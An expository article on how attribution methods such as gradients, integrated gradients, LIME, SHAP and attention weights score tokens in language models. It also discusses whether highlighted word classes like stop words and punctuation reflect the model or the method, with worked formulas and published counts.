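# Which Words Attribution Methods Highlight in Language Models, and Whether the Highlights Reflect the Model or the Method

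## What attribution methods compute and what a highlighted word can mean

An attribution method scores every word and punctuation mark in a language model's input by how much it influenced one particular output. Software usually shows the scores as highlights over the text. Developers use them to debug classifiers, and researchers use them to study what models rely on. Both groups soon find that different methods produce different highlights for the same model and text.

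Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, give an example that uses a 13-token text about shipyard workers (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). The model's task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Kamp and colleagues scored the tokens with six methods and kept the four highest for each. No two methods gave the same four, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one top four. Most methods did, however, highlight at least one token in each of the two verb phrases, "are standing" and "are unloading".

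In a second example, from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four methods on a film-review sentence that a model had classified by sentiment. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the model has learned to link actors' names with good or bad reviews could not tell from these scores whether it has.

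### Tokens, word classes and the top k

The model in the shipyard example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's 2018 model BERT. It reads "unloading" as two tokens, "un" and "##loading", where the hash signs show that the piece continues a word. An attribution method scores each piece separately. BERT's input format also adds special tokens that aren't in the text, a classification marker (CLS) at the start and a separator (SEP) after each sentence. Attribution methods score these too, and researchers often drop them before ranking the remaining tokens.

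To compare highlights across thousands of texts, researchers sort the tokens by part of speech (noun, verb, determiner and so on) or into two broader groups. Content words, such as "shipyard" and "standing", name things and properties. Function words, such as "the" and "are", mainly mark grammar. Stop words are the words on a fixed list of very common words, mostly function words. Many of these lists include "not", even though it can reverse the meaning of a review.

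Most comparisons use only the top-k tokens, the k tokens with the highest scores in one input. Kamp and colleagues set k to 4 because human annotators had marked four important words per example on average, with a standard deviation of three. Other studies fix k somewhere between 1 and 10, or set it to a tenth of the input's length. A low k can leave out tokens that mattered, while a high k makes methods look more alike than they are. In the shipyard workers example, all six methods would have agreed perfectly at k = 13.

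### The formulas

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function that maps a text of *n* tokens to *n* numbers. The methods differ in what the numbers measure.

A model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token *i*, $x$ is the whole input, and $f(x)$ is the output under study. In a classifier, $f(x)$ is the score or probability of one label, and one set of attributions covers the prediction. A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token it produces, so a method has to compute a new set of attributions each time, as Zhao and Shan (2024) point out in *ReAGent*.

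The simplest methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the embedding of one token changes slightly:

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

This is again a vector of *d* numbers, and a highlight needs one. Three reductions are common:

$$\text{L1: } \sum_{j=1}^{d} |g_{ij}| \qquad \text{L2: } \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}^2} \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}$$

The L1 and L2 norms are never negative, but the mean keeps the sign of each component, so positive and negative components can cancel and change the ranking of the tokens.

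A gradient measures how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in a feature. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, distinguishes this from how much the feature contributes to the output. In a linear model, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each $x_i$ is a single number, the gradient for feature *i* is its weight, $w_i$, but the feature adds $w_i x_i$ to the output. A feature with weight 0.1 and value 50 adds 5 to the output, while one with weight 2 and value 1 adds only 2, even though its gradient is twenty times as large.

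*Gradient × input* carries the product over to neural networks:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i$$

Gradient × input estimates how much a token contributed, assuming the model behaves like a linear function, and the estimate can be negative. The sign may explain some of the confusion over "eastwood", which ranked first under the L2 norm of the gradient and last under gradient × input. A token that strongly lowers the predicted label's score can rank first by size and last by signed value, even when both calculations are correct.

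Gradient and gradient × input both fail where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores assign *x* no importance, although the output depends only on *x*.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the input with a reference input $b$ that stands for the absence of information. For text this is often a row of zero vectors, or of padding or mask tokens, and the choice affects which words score high. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from the reference to the real input:

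$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with reference 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives the right answer, 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness, so each score is a token's share of the difference in output between the text and the reference. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough for most purposes.

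*Occlusion*, or leave-one-out, needs no gradients. It removes a token, runs the model again and records the change:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Measuring the effect of removing one token while keeping all the others misses redundancy. In "This movie is great. I love it", if a model needs only one of "great" and "love", removing either word alone will hardly change its output, so both words score low.

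LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many random subsets of tokens and fits a simple model to the results. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros saying which tokens remain, and $f(z)$ the output for that partial text. LIME looks for the numbers $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big[f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big]^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

where $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to partial texts close to the original and $\Omega$ penalises complicated solutions. The score $\phi_i$ is the weight of token *i* in a linear approximation of the model around this one text.

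Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the tokens. With $N$ for the set of all *n* tokens and $f(S)$ for the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The formula averages the effect of adding token *i* over all the orders in which one could build up the text. For a text of 20 tokens that already means over a million subsets. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of approximations that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It treats an absent token as unknown and defines $f(S)$ as the output one would expect given only the tokens in $S$. Lundberg and Lee also showed how close LIME is to Shapley values. The two differ only in the weighting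 and the penalty. If one drops $\Omega$ and sets

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens kept, LIME's regression returns the Shapley values.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP share a weakness because a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected early on that such inputs could distort Shapley-based scores.

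*Attention weights* are the odd ones out, because the model computes them itself. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind BERT and most later language models, the new vector at position *j* is a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, t(x_i)$$

where *t* is a transformation that the model has learned. The weight $a_{ij}$ says how much of the vector at position *i* goes into the vector at position *j*, in one layer. To get attributions for a classifier, people commonly take the weights that lead into the CLS position, from which the model reads off its answer, and average them over the model's parallel attention heads.

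A token's attention weight is a fact about the model, but it may not be the fact the reader wants. Lyu and colleagues explain that the vectors in later layers already hold information from other tokens, so a weight on the position of "great" need not be a weight on the word "great". A high weight also need not affect the output. They describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in which a model that predicts people's occupations was trained to put almost no attention on "he" and "she" but still used those words. Someone who judged the model by its attention weights would have wrongly concluded that it had no gender bias.

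Because attribution methods define credit in different ways, some of them can disagree without any being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller along the entire path and so it alone limits the output. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each variable, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Both answers describe the function correctly, but a reader who saw only the highlights from each method would think that one had failed.

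### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution methods are usually judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what the model relied on. This differs from plausibility, the degree to which people would highlight the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing the two, and their distinction has since become standard.

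Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples of how an explanation's faithfulness to the model can differ from how convincing it is to readers. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If readers were asked which words they would go by and then shown their own answers as the explanation, they would find it entirely convincing, even though it would contain no information about the model.

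Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and distrust it when they did not, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model reached its answers. Highlights can therefore be useful and fall on sensible words without being faithful to the model.

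A highlight that looks implausible, such as a comma, may still reflect what the model relied on. Schuff and colleagues warn that readers may underrate a punctuation mark even when its high score is correct, because they assume the model reads as they do. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation. Researchers have turned to other checks, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those tokens are kept.

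### Four meanings of a highlighted full stop

Suppose a method gives its highest score to a full stop. At least four different states of affairs could lie behind that.

The model may be using the token soundly. A full stop, for example, helps a model predict the next token because a capital letter usually follows. Common function words can also be decisive. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell what type of answer a question calls for and applied integrated gradients to it. "How many" scored high for numeric answers, much as it would in a hand-written rule, even though both words appear on common stop-word lists.

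The model may instead rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound reason for it. The same question classifier used the name "charles" as a sign that the question called for a yes or no answer. Bastings and colleagues mention BERT models, trained on film reviews, that largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". A full stop could be such a cue if, say, the people who wrote the negative examples tended to leave it out. Highlighting the full stop would then faithfully reflect the model's reliance on it, which is the kind of problem a developer hopes to find.

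The model may also use the full stop's position to store information about the words before it. Each layer mixes vectors from different positions, so the vector above the full stop can come to hold this information, and later layers can read it from there. Attention weights on that position would then be high because later layers use what is stored there. A method that works on the input embeddings might also give the full stop a high score, if the model needs the mark in order to collect the information there. Such a score is faithful in that the model does depend on the token, but it does not show which earlier words the information came from.

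Finally, the score may be a method artefact, meaning that it comes from how the method computes its numbers and does not reflect how the model uses the input. This is the only one of the four possibilities that is a fault of the method. When people speak of a model reasoning about the task, they usually mean only the sound use.

Ruling out one of these explanations does not rule out the others. Kamp and colleagues found that some of the methods they tested put full stops in their top four fairly often. They argue that the preference probably comes from the methods, because nearly every input in their data consists of two sentences that each end in a full stop, so full stops can hardly help tell one label from another. This is a good argument against the model using full stops as a shortcut, but it could still use them to store information, and a mark that is always there would be ideal for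 that. Kamp and colleagues also suggest that these methods may pick up roughly where in the sentence the important signal lies but miss the exact word. This could be because the model moved the information to the full stop or because the method blurred its location, and they leave the question open.

A systematic bias in attributions does not prove that the method produced it. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) describes a lexical bias, where attributions systematically fall on particular words or punctuation marks, and a position bias, where they fall on particular places in the input. The paper traces both to the attribution method, the type of model, and the random seed that sets the model's starting weights before training. A bias that comes from the model or its seed may accurately reflect an unusual model.

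Lyu and colleagues give an example from sentiment analysis in which an explanation assigns high scores to "the" and "a" and low scores to "awesome" and "great". Either the model relies on the uninformative words, perhaps because of an accidental correlation in the data, or it relies on the content words and the explanation is wrong. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is true. The two possibilities also overlap, because a model could store evidence from "great" at the position of "the" and then depend on that position.

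Sundararajan and colleagues met the same problem in 2017. They reported that every experimental test they could think of failed to separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method, or either of these from the side effects of altering the input. They therefore started from mathematical properties that any sound method must have. One is that a feature must get a non-zero score if changing it alone, from its reference value to its actual value, changes the prediction. Another is that two networks with identical outputs for every input must get identical attributions. They argued that integrated gradients was the natural method to meet such requirements, and that starting from such properties rules out artefacts of the method. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*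 (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes these counterexamples and offers four sets of axioms that do single out the method.

Even a valid proof that only one method satisfies a set of axioms would not explain why that method highlights a full stop. Lyu and colleagues object that such axioms are at best necessary conditions, so a method that satisfies them all may still mislead. They reject outright the axiom that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, because two sorting algorithms can return the same list for every input and work in entirely different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is a matter of degree and may vary by task, model or input. A full stop's score can reflect partly the model and partly the method.

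## Counts of highlighted word classes in different tasks

One highlighted full stop is hard to interpret, so researchers look for patterns across thousands of texts by counting how often each part of speech reaches the top k. Each count has to be compared with the base rate, which is the share of all tokens in the texts that belong to that class. If nouns fill 30% of the top places in texts where 30% of the tokens are nouns, the method highlights nouns no more often than random selection would.

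### Sentiment and fake reviews

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, counted word classes in three sets of English reviews. Two sentiment classification tasks used Yelp reviews, which average 135 tokens, and single sentences about films, which average 20. In the third task, deception detection, a model had to tell genuine TripAdvisor reviews from fake ones by paid crowdworkers.

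They trained several kinds of model. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear model with one weight per word, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, reads the text in order and then takes an attention-weighted average over its words. BERT was the most accurate on every task and XGBoost the least accurate. On Yelp, BERT's accuracy was 95.5% and XGBoost's was 88.8%.

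Lai and colleagues scored the words with LIME, with SHAP and with a measure built into each model. The built-in measure was the size of the weights for the SVM, the gain from splitting the data on a word for XGBoost, and the attention weights for the two neural networks. They kept the ten words with the largest absolute scores, or five for the film sentences. In a Yelp review of a burrito restaurant, most of the lists included "fresh" and "favorite", but they otherwise differed a good deal. The top ten by BERT's attention weights included a full stop, "me" and "i", while LIME's top ten for the SVM included "the", "be", "and" and "you".

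Lai and colleagues expected adjectives to matter more in sentiment classification and pronouns more in deception detection, where earlier research had pointed to pronouns. They were right about adjectives, but pronouns did not consistently stand out in the deception task. The LSTM's attention in that task fell heavily on nouns. Determiners such as "the" and "a" made up a smaller share of the top words than of the texts in every case. For the SVM, this result describes the model as well as the highlights, because the weights that Lai and colleagues ranked are the model, whereas results from attention weights may describe only the highlights.

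Determiners may be scarce among the highlighted words partly because of how Lai and colleagues counted. They scored each distinct word once per review, so "the" could take only one of the top ten places even if it occurred eight times. They describe their base rate as covering all words in the test set, so it seems to count all eight occurrences. If so, determiners would look scarce even if a method picked distinct words at random.

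LIME and SHAP usually highlighted a mix of word classes closer to that of the whole text than the built-in measures did, with some exceptions for the LSTM and BERT. This doesn't necessarily make them better, because random picks would come even closer, so noise in the scores would also bring the mix closer to that of the text. LIME's scores could be noisy because it had only 1,000 partial texts from which to estimate the weights of all the words in a review. Noise might also explain why SHAP's top words for BERT were an exception to the general finding that any two methods overlap clearly more than chance. But it can't explain why LIME's top words for different models resembled each other more than the built-in ones did, since random picks would not show that similarity.

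### Question answering

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) give much more detailed figures in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*. They trained BERT models to mark where the answer to a question starts and ends in a passage. They used two datasets: SQuAD, with passages of 100 to 300 words, and DuoRC, with passages that average 500.

Ramnath and colleagues applied integrated gradients separately to each of BERT's 12 layers. At layer 0, the method works on the input embeddings, as usual. At a higher layer, it treats the vectors that enter that layer as the input and ignores how the layers below produced them. They used zeros as the reference input and approximated the integral with 50 steps. They scored each word by the L2 norm of its attribution vector and kept the five passage words with the highest scores.

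| Share of the top five words (%) | SQuAD, layer 0 | SQuAD, layer 11 | DuoRC, layer 0 | DuoRC, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns and numbers | 49.6 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Verbs | 12.9 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Adjectives | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Adverbs | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stop words | 12.6 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Punctuation | 11.4 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| Words in the answer | 27.0 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 |
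| Words that also occur in the question | 22.9 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 6.0 |
| Words close to the answer | 9.5 | 13.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |

Across all the layers, nouns and numbers took 47 to 58% of the places on SQuAD, stop words 11 to 20% and punctuation 5 to 12%. On DuoRC the ranges were 52 to 61%, 8 to 13% and 6 to 13%. It surprised Ramnath and colleagues that stop words and punctuation each got about as large a share as verbs or adjectives. (The word classes add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because a word like "was" is both a verb and a stop word.)

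Much of the noun share follows from the task. In SQuAD, 82% of the words in the answers are nouns or numbers, and at layer 11, 35% of the top words lay in the answer. If those were typical answer words, they account for about 28 of the 55 percentage points for nouns and numbers. Nouns and numbers would then make up about 40% of the highlights outside the answer. The 55% therefore partly reflects what people ask questions about, not just a general tendency of integrated gradients to highlight nouns.

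From the lower to the higher layers, the share of answer words rose and the share of question words fell. Ramnath and colleagues infer that BERT first matches the question to the passage and then concentrates on the answer. The trend for words close to the answer was less steady. On DuoRC, their share fell to 16% at layer 10 before rising to 34% at layer 11. Because later layers mix information between positions, the counts above layer 0 are strictly counts of positions, not words.

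Ramnath and colleagues looked separately at questions that begin with "how many" or "how much", where other numbers in the passage could mislead the model. The top five contained 5.6% of the numbers in a SQuAD passage at layer 0 and 17.7% at layer 10. In one passage about the Super Bowl, the correct answer was "eight", but the later layers also gave high scores to "four" and "second". BERT still answered 87% of SQuAD's "how many" and "how much" questions exactly right. High scores on the wrong numbers might mean that BERT considered and rejected them, or that the method gives high scores to any vector that resembles the answer's, and counting highlighted words can't distinguish these explanations.

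### Correcting for how common a class is

The representation ratio divides a class's share of the highlights by its base rate. If $h_c$ of the $h$ highlighted tokens and $n_c$ of all $n$ tokens belong to class $c$, the ratio is

$$R_c = \frac{h_c / h}{n_c / n}$$

Random highlighting gives a ratio of 1 on average. A ratio of 2 means that the class's share of the highlighted words is twice its share of the text.

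Ramnath and colleagues do not report base rates, but they print three complete sentences from SQuAD passages, which are enough for a worked example. The sentences contain 51 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks. Of these, 21 (41%) are on the stop-word list of NLTK, a common Python toolkit for language processing, and 5 (10%) are punctuation marks. With the highlights at layer 0, this gives

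$$R_{\text{stop}} = \frac{12.6}{41.2} \approx 0.31 \qquad R_{\text{punct}} = \frac{11.4}{9.8} \approx 1.16$$

Stop words and punctuation marks had nearly the same share of the top five, but relative to how common each is, punctuation marks got almost four times as many highlights as stop words.

Three sentences are a tiny sample, but the result for stop words is more reliable than the one for punctuation. For stop words to reach a ratio of 1 in any layer, they would have to make up less than 20% of SQuAD's tokens, and they are far more common than that in ordinary English. In the burrito review that Lai and colleagues print, they make up 28 of the 72 tokens, or 39%. So in this task, integrated gradients did highlight stop words less often than their share of the tokens would predict. For punctuation, one more comma in the three sentences would raise the base rate to 11.5% and push the ratio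 just below 1.

Classes also compete for places. If every token belongs to exactly one class, the ratios, weighted by the base rates, must average 1:

$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} R_c = 1$$

Answer words take 27% of the highlights, leaving 73% for all other words and punctuation. If the answers contain no punctuation, then punctuation took 11.4 of those 73 percentage points at layer 0, or 16% of the highlights outside the answer. That would be 1.6 times the same rough base rate. In SQuAD, stop words seem to get few highlights, and punctuation seems to get a normal share or possibly more.

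### Grammar

In *Using Integrated Gradients and Constituency Parse Trees to explain Linguistic Acceptability*, Nayak and Timmapathini (2021) counted phrases instead of words. Their BERT model judged whether sentences were grammatical, and they added up the integrated-gradients scores of the words in each phrase. One group of test sentences consisted of questions, such as "what did rebecca read?" and the ungrammatical "what did rebecca read the book?".

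In the grammatical questions, the final punctuation mark had the third-highest score of all the patterns when averaged over BERT's layers, behind only patterns that covered the whole question. In the ungrammatical questions, it ranked eighth. This is a high rank for a single token, because longer phrases have more words contributing to their scores. Grammatical and ungrammatical questions end in the same mark, so it is no more likely to be a shortcut than the full stops in natural language inference, though the model may store information at that token.

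### Translation

In translation, each output word has its own attribution scores, so the scores form a grid of source words and translated words. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, computed these grids for four language pairs with Opus-MT, a family of translation models. They compared gradients, attention weights and value zeroing, which blanks out the information one token passes to the others and measures how much their vectors change. For each source word, they kept only the strongest link to a translated word.

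They then measured recall, the share of all source and translated word pairs with the same part of speech that the links covered. From French to English, attention covered 27% of the pairs, gradients 25% and value zeroing 15%. From Spanish to Italian, the figures were 41%, 29% and 21%. When they matched words by grammatical role, such as subject or object, recall was lower, between 4% and 32% across all language pairs and methods.

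These percentages are weak evidence that a method favours particular word classes, because a noun usually translates as a noun, so any method that finds the right counterpart will link words of the same class. The highest possible percentage can also be well below 100%. If a sentence and its translation each have four nouns, there are 16 noun pairs, but one link per source noun can cover at most four of them, or 25%. Random links to a translation of 25 words would cover about 4%.

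Nourbakhsh and colleagues also used the grids to compare the methods. They trained translation models from scratch, building the links into the models' attention during training and testing. They scored the translations with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference translation. For comparison, they trained other models with grids that only marked which source and target words had the same part of speech or grammatical role.

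| BLEU with different grids | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grid | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Gradients | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
| Value zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Same part of speech | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |
| Same grammatical role | 37.7 | 38.2 | 15.1 | 13.8 |

These results don't establish that attention and value zeroing are more faithful than gradients, because the grids contain information about the reference translation. Computing a grid requires that translation as well as the source sentence, and the new model receives the grid even at test time, a requirement that Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a link from the third source word to the fifth word of the translation reveals something about the word order of the sentence that BLEU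 will compare with the model's output.

For French–English and Spanish–Italian, the part-of-speech grids raised BLEU by more than any attribution method did, even though they can't be faithful to any translation model. They come from a tagger and a comparison of the two sentences, not from attributions. So the poor result for gradients may mean only that their links contain less information about the reference translation.

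### Larger and newer models

Few published counts cover decoder-only models, which predict each token from the ones before it and are the type behind today's chatbots. Most of these counts are for small or older models. There appear to be none for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) comes closest to a standard tally of highlighted word classes. The study gave GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 (0.1 to 7 billion parameters) the text of several spoken stories, ten words at a time, and used attribution methods to score how much each word influenced the prediction of the next word. In all three models, interjections (words like "oh") had the highest mean score and adpositions (words like "of" and "in") the lowest. Nouns, names and adjectives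 were spread over a wide middle range. Adverbs and numerals scored little higher than function words.

Because these are mean scores per word, they already allow for the base rate. If no score $s_i$ is negative, a class's share of the total score divided by its share of the words equals its mean score divided by the overall mean:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in c} s_i \,\big/\, \sum_i s_i}{n_c / n} = \frac{\bar{s}_c}{\bar{s}}$$

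A few high scores can raise the mean for a rare word class, and interjections are rare in most texts. Rahimi and colleagues also added up the scores of each word's pieces, which could favour long, uncommon words because they tend to be split into more pieces. Most of those words are content words.

Rahimi and colleagues also scored the layers separately, using a method related to integrated gradients. In the early layers, scores differed between word classes. In the last layer, every class had a mean score of about 0.1, because the most recent of the ten words received almost the whole score, whatever it was. They point out that this may come from the architecture, since a decoder-only model predicts from the last position alone. The BERT models of Ramnath and colleagues had to evaluate every passage position as a possible start or end of the answer, which may be why word classes still differed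 in their last layer.

Totals, unlike means, need to be corrected for how common each word class is. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) studied sentence embeddings, single vectors that stand for whole sentences. They found that nouns, verbs and names contributed the most to the embeddings of a small BERT-based model, and punctuation far less. But these embeddings are averages of the token vectors, so a common class contributes a lot simply because it has many tokens. They don't describe dividing by base rates. They also measured the contributions indirectly, by splitting the vectors into 64 learned components and crediting each class according to how often its tokens activated them.

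Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, identified important words in prompts with a method that does not need access to a model's internals. They took seven short instructions that people add to a task to get better answers, such as "Let's think step-by-step". They removed each word or replaced it with a synonym or a related word, and counted it as important if this changed the output significantly more than rerunning the unchanged prompt did. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mixtral and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Nouns made up 47.4 to 65.9% of the important words, depending on the model.

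By a hand count, the seven instructions contain 72 words, of which 14 are nouns, or 19 if "step-by-step" counts as a noun. The base rate for nouns is therefore 19% or 26%, and their representation ratio lies between 1.8 and 3.4. This assumes that all seven instructions had equal weight per word, which may not hold exactly. The preference for nouns is marked, but it rests on about a dozen different nouns that describe the task, including "problem", "answer" and "translation". The replacements may also have favored nouns, because swapping "breath" for "pause" gives a new instruction, whereas "the" has few substitutes.

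Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, trained Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Mistral models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to detect hate speech, among other tasks. They write that integrated gradients often highlights a narrow set of toxic keywords and misses words that matter in context, but they did not count word classes. When they masked the top words, the models' accuracy fell by 35 to 57%, which fits a focus on slurs.

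Their other evidence is a comparison with GPT-4.1's lists of important words. They argue that integrated gradients found fewer of the listed words than their own method but ranked them better. The differences are small. Integrated gradients found 60 to 62% of the words, against 64 to 65% for their method, and ranked them better for only one of the three models. In one hateful sentence they print, the top words from integrated gradients for the Llama model included "mean", "know" and "bag" alongside the slurs. GPT-4.1 was also supposed to leave stop words off its lists, so the comparison can't show whether integrated gradients highlights them.

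Parts of speech may not be the most useful way to group tokens. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to recognise relations, such as that between a bridge and the river it crosses. They then traced the classifiers' decisions back to the tokens and sorted these by how typical they were of the predicted relation. Slightly under half of the positive attribution score fell on typical words. Sorting by typicality is more useful for finding shortcuts than counting nouns, because "bridge" may be a shortcut for this relation and "river" may not, though both are nouns. However, the scores explain the added classifier's decisions, not the language model's own behaviour.

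### When only the output changes

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, kept the model, text and method the same and changed only the output they explained. They used five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, integrated gradients, and a chapter of a Harry Potter novel that eight people had read in a brain scanner. The two outputs were the model's prediction of the next word and a linear function's prediction of the readers' brain activity from the model's internal vectors.

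The most important words for the two predictions overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. Next-word prediction relied mainly on words that carry nearby grammatical cues, while brain-activity prediction gave more weight to meaning and to words that move the story along, such as characters' names and verbs of action or speech. A word-class profile therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, method, text and output. The profile from SQuAD can't be assumed to hold for sentiment, or even for another output of the same model.

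Counts can refute general claims. Ramnath and colleagues' figures, for example, are enough to reject the idea that integrated gradients highlights only content words. But counts are poor evidence of what causes the highlights. A high ratio for punctuation could come from the model or from the method, and counting more texts would make the ratio more precise without showing which. Separating the two explanations requires holding the model fixed and changing the method, or the other way round.

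## Different methods applied to the same model

If two methods score the same text for the same output of the same model, and one highlights nouns while the other highlights determiners, the difference must come from the methods. Such comparisons are therefore better evidence of what a method contributes than any count of the words a single method highlights. They don't show which method is right. One or both may be wrong, or both may be correct but measure different things, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do for $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

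Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most of the 25 said two explanations disagreed if their top features, the order of those features or their signs differed. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

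How much the methods disagree depends on the model. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared complete rankings of tokens using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between methods, excluding pairs of closely related ones, was 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Ignoring ties, this means that two methods ordered on average 71% of token pairs the same way for the LSTM but only 55% for DistilBERT, where random rankings would give 50%. The level of agreement between two methods on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

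Comparing complete rankings can also exaggerate the disagreement. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), includes a film-review sentence in which nearly every method highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01. The methods mostly disagreed about the order of words that readers would ignore. Comparing only the top few tokens avoids this problem.

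### Two groups of methods

Kamp and colleagues, who also gave the shipyard example above, made the most detailed comparison of word classes. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference in which annotators marked the important words. They trained DistilBERT ten times on about 549,000 pairs, each time with a different random seed, and kept the model whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. They then applied the attribution methods to about 9,800 test pairs and kept each method's four highest-scoring tokens.

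Their six methods were LIME, Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP that scores groups of tokens in a hierarchy), the plain gradient, gradient × input and two versions of integrated gradients. What they call "Integrated Gradient × Input" is the standard form of integrated gradients. Their "Integrated Gradient" leaves out the factor $(x_i - b_i)$ and is called "unmultiplied" here.

Gradient × input and both versions of integrated gradients highlighted many stop words and punctuation marks. The plain gradient, LIME and SHAP highlighted fewer, as did the human annotators.

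| | Stop words (% of top four) | Punctuation (% of top four) | Representation ratio for punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 40 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients, unmultiplied | 38 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients, standard | 34 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Partition SHAP | 21 | 3 | 0.4 |
| LIME | 20 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | 14 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Human annotators | 20 | 1 | 0.1 |

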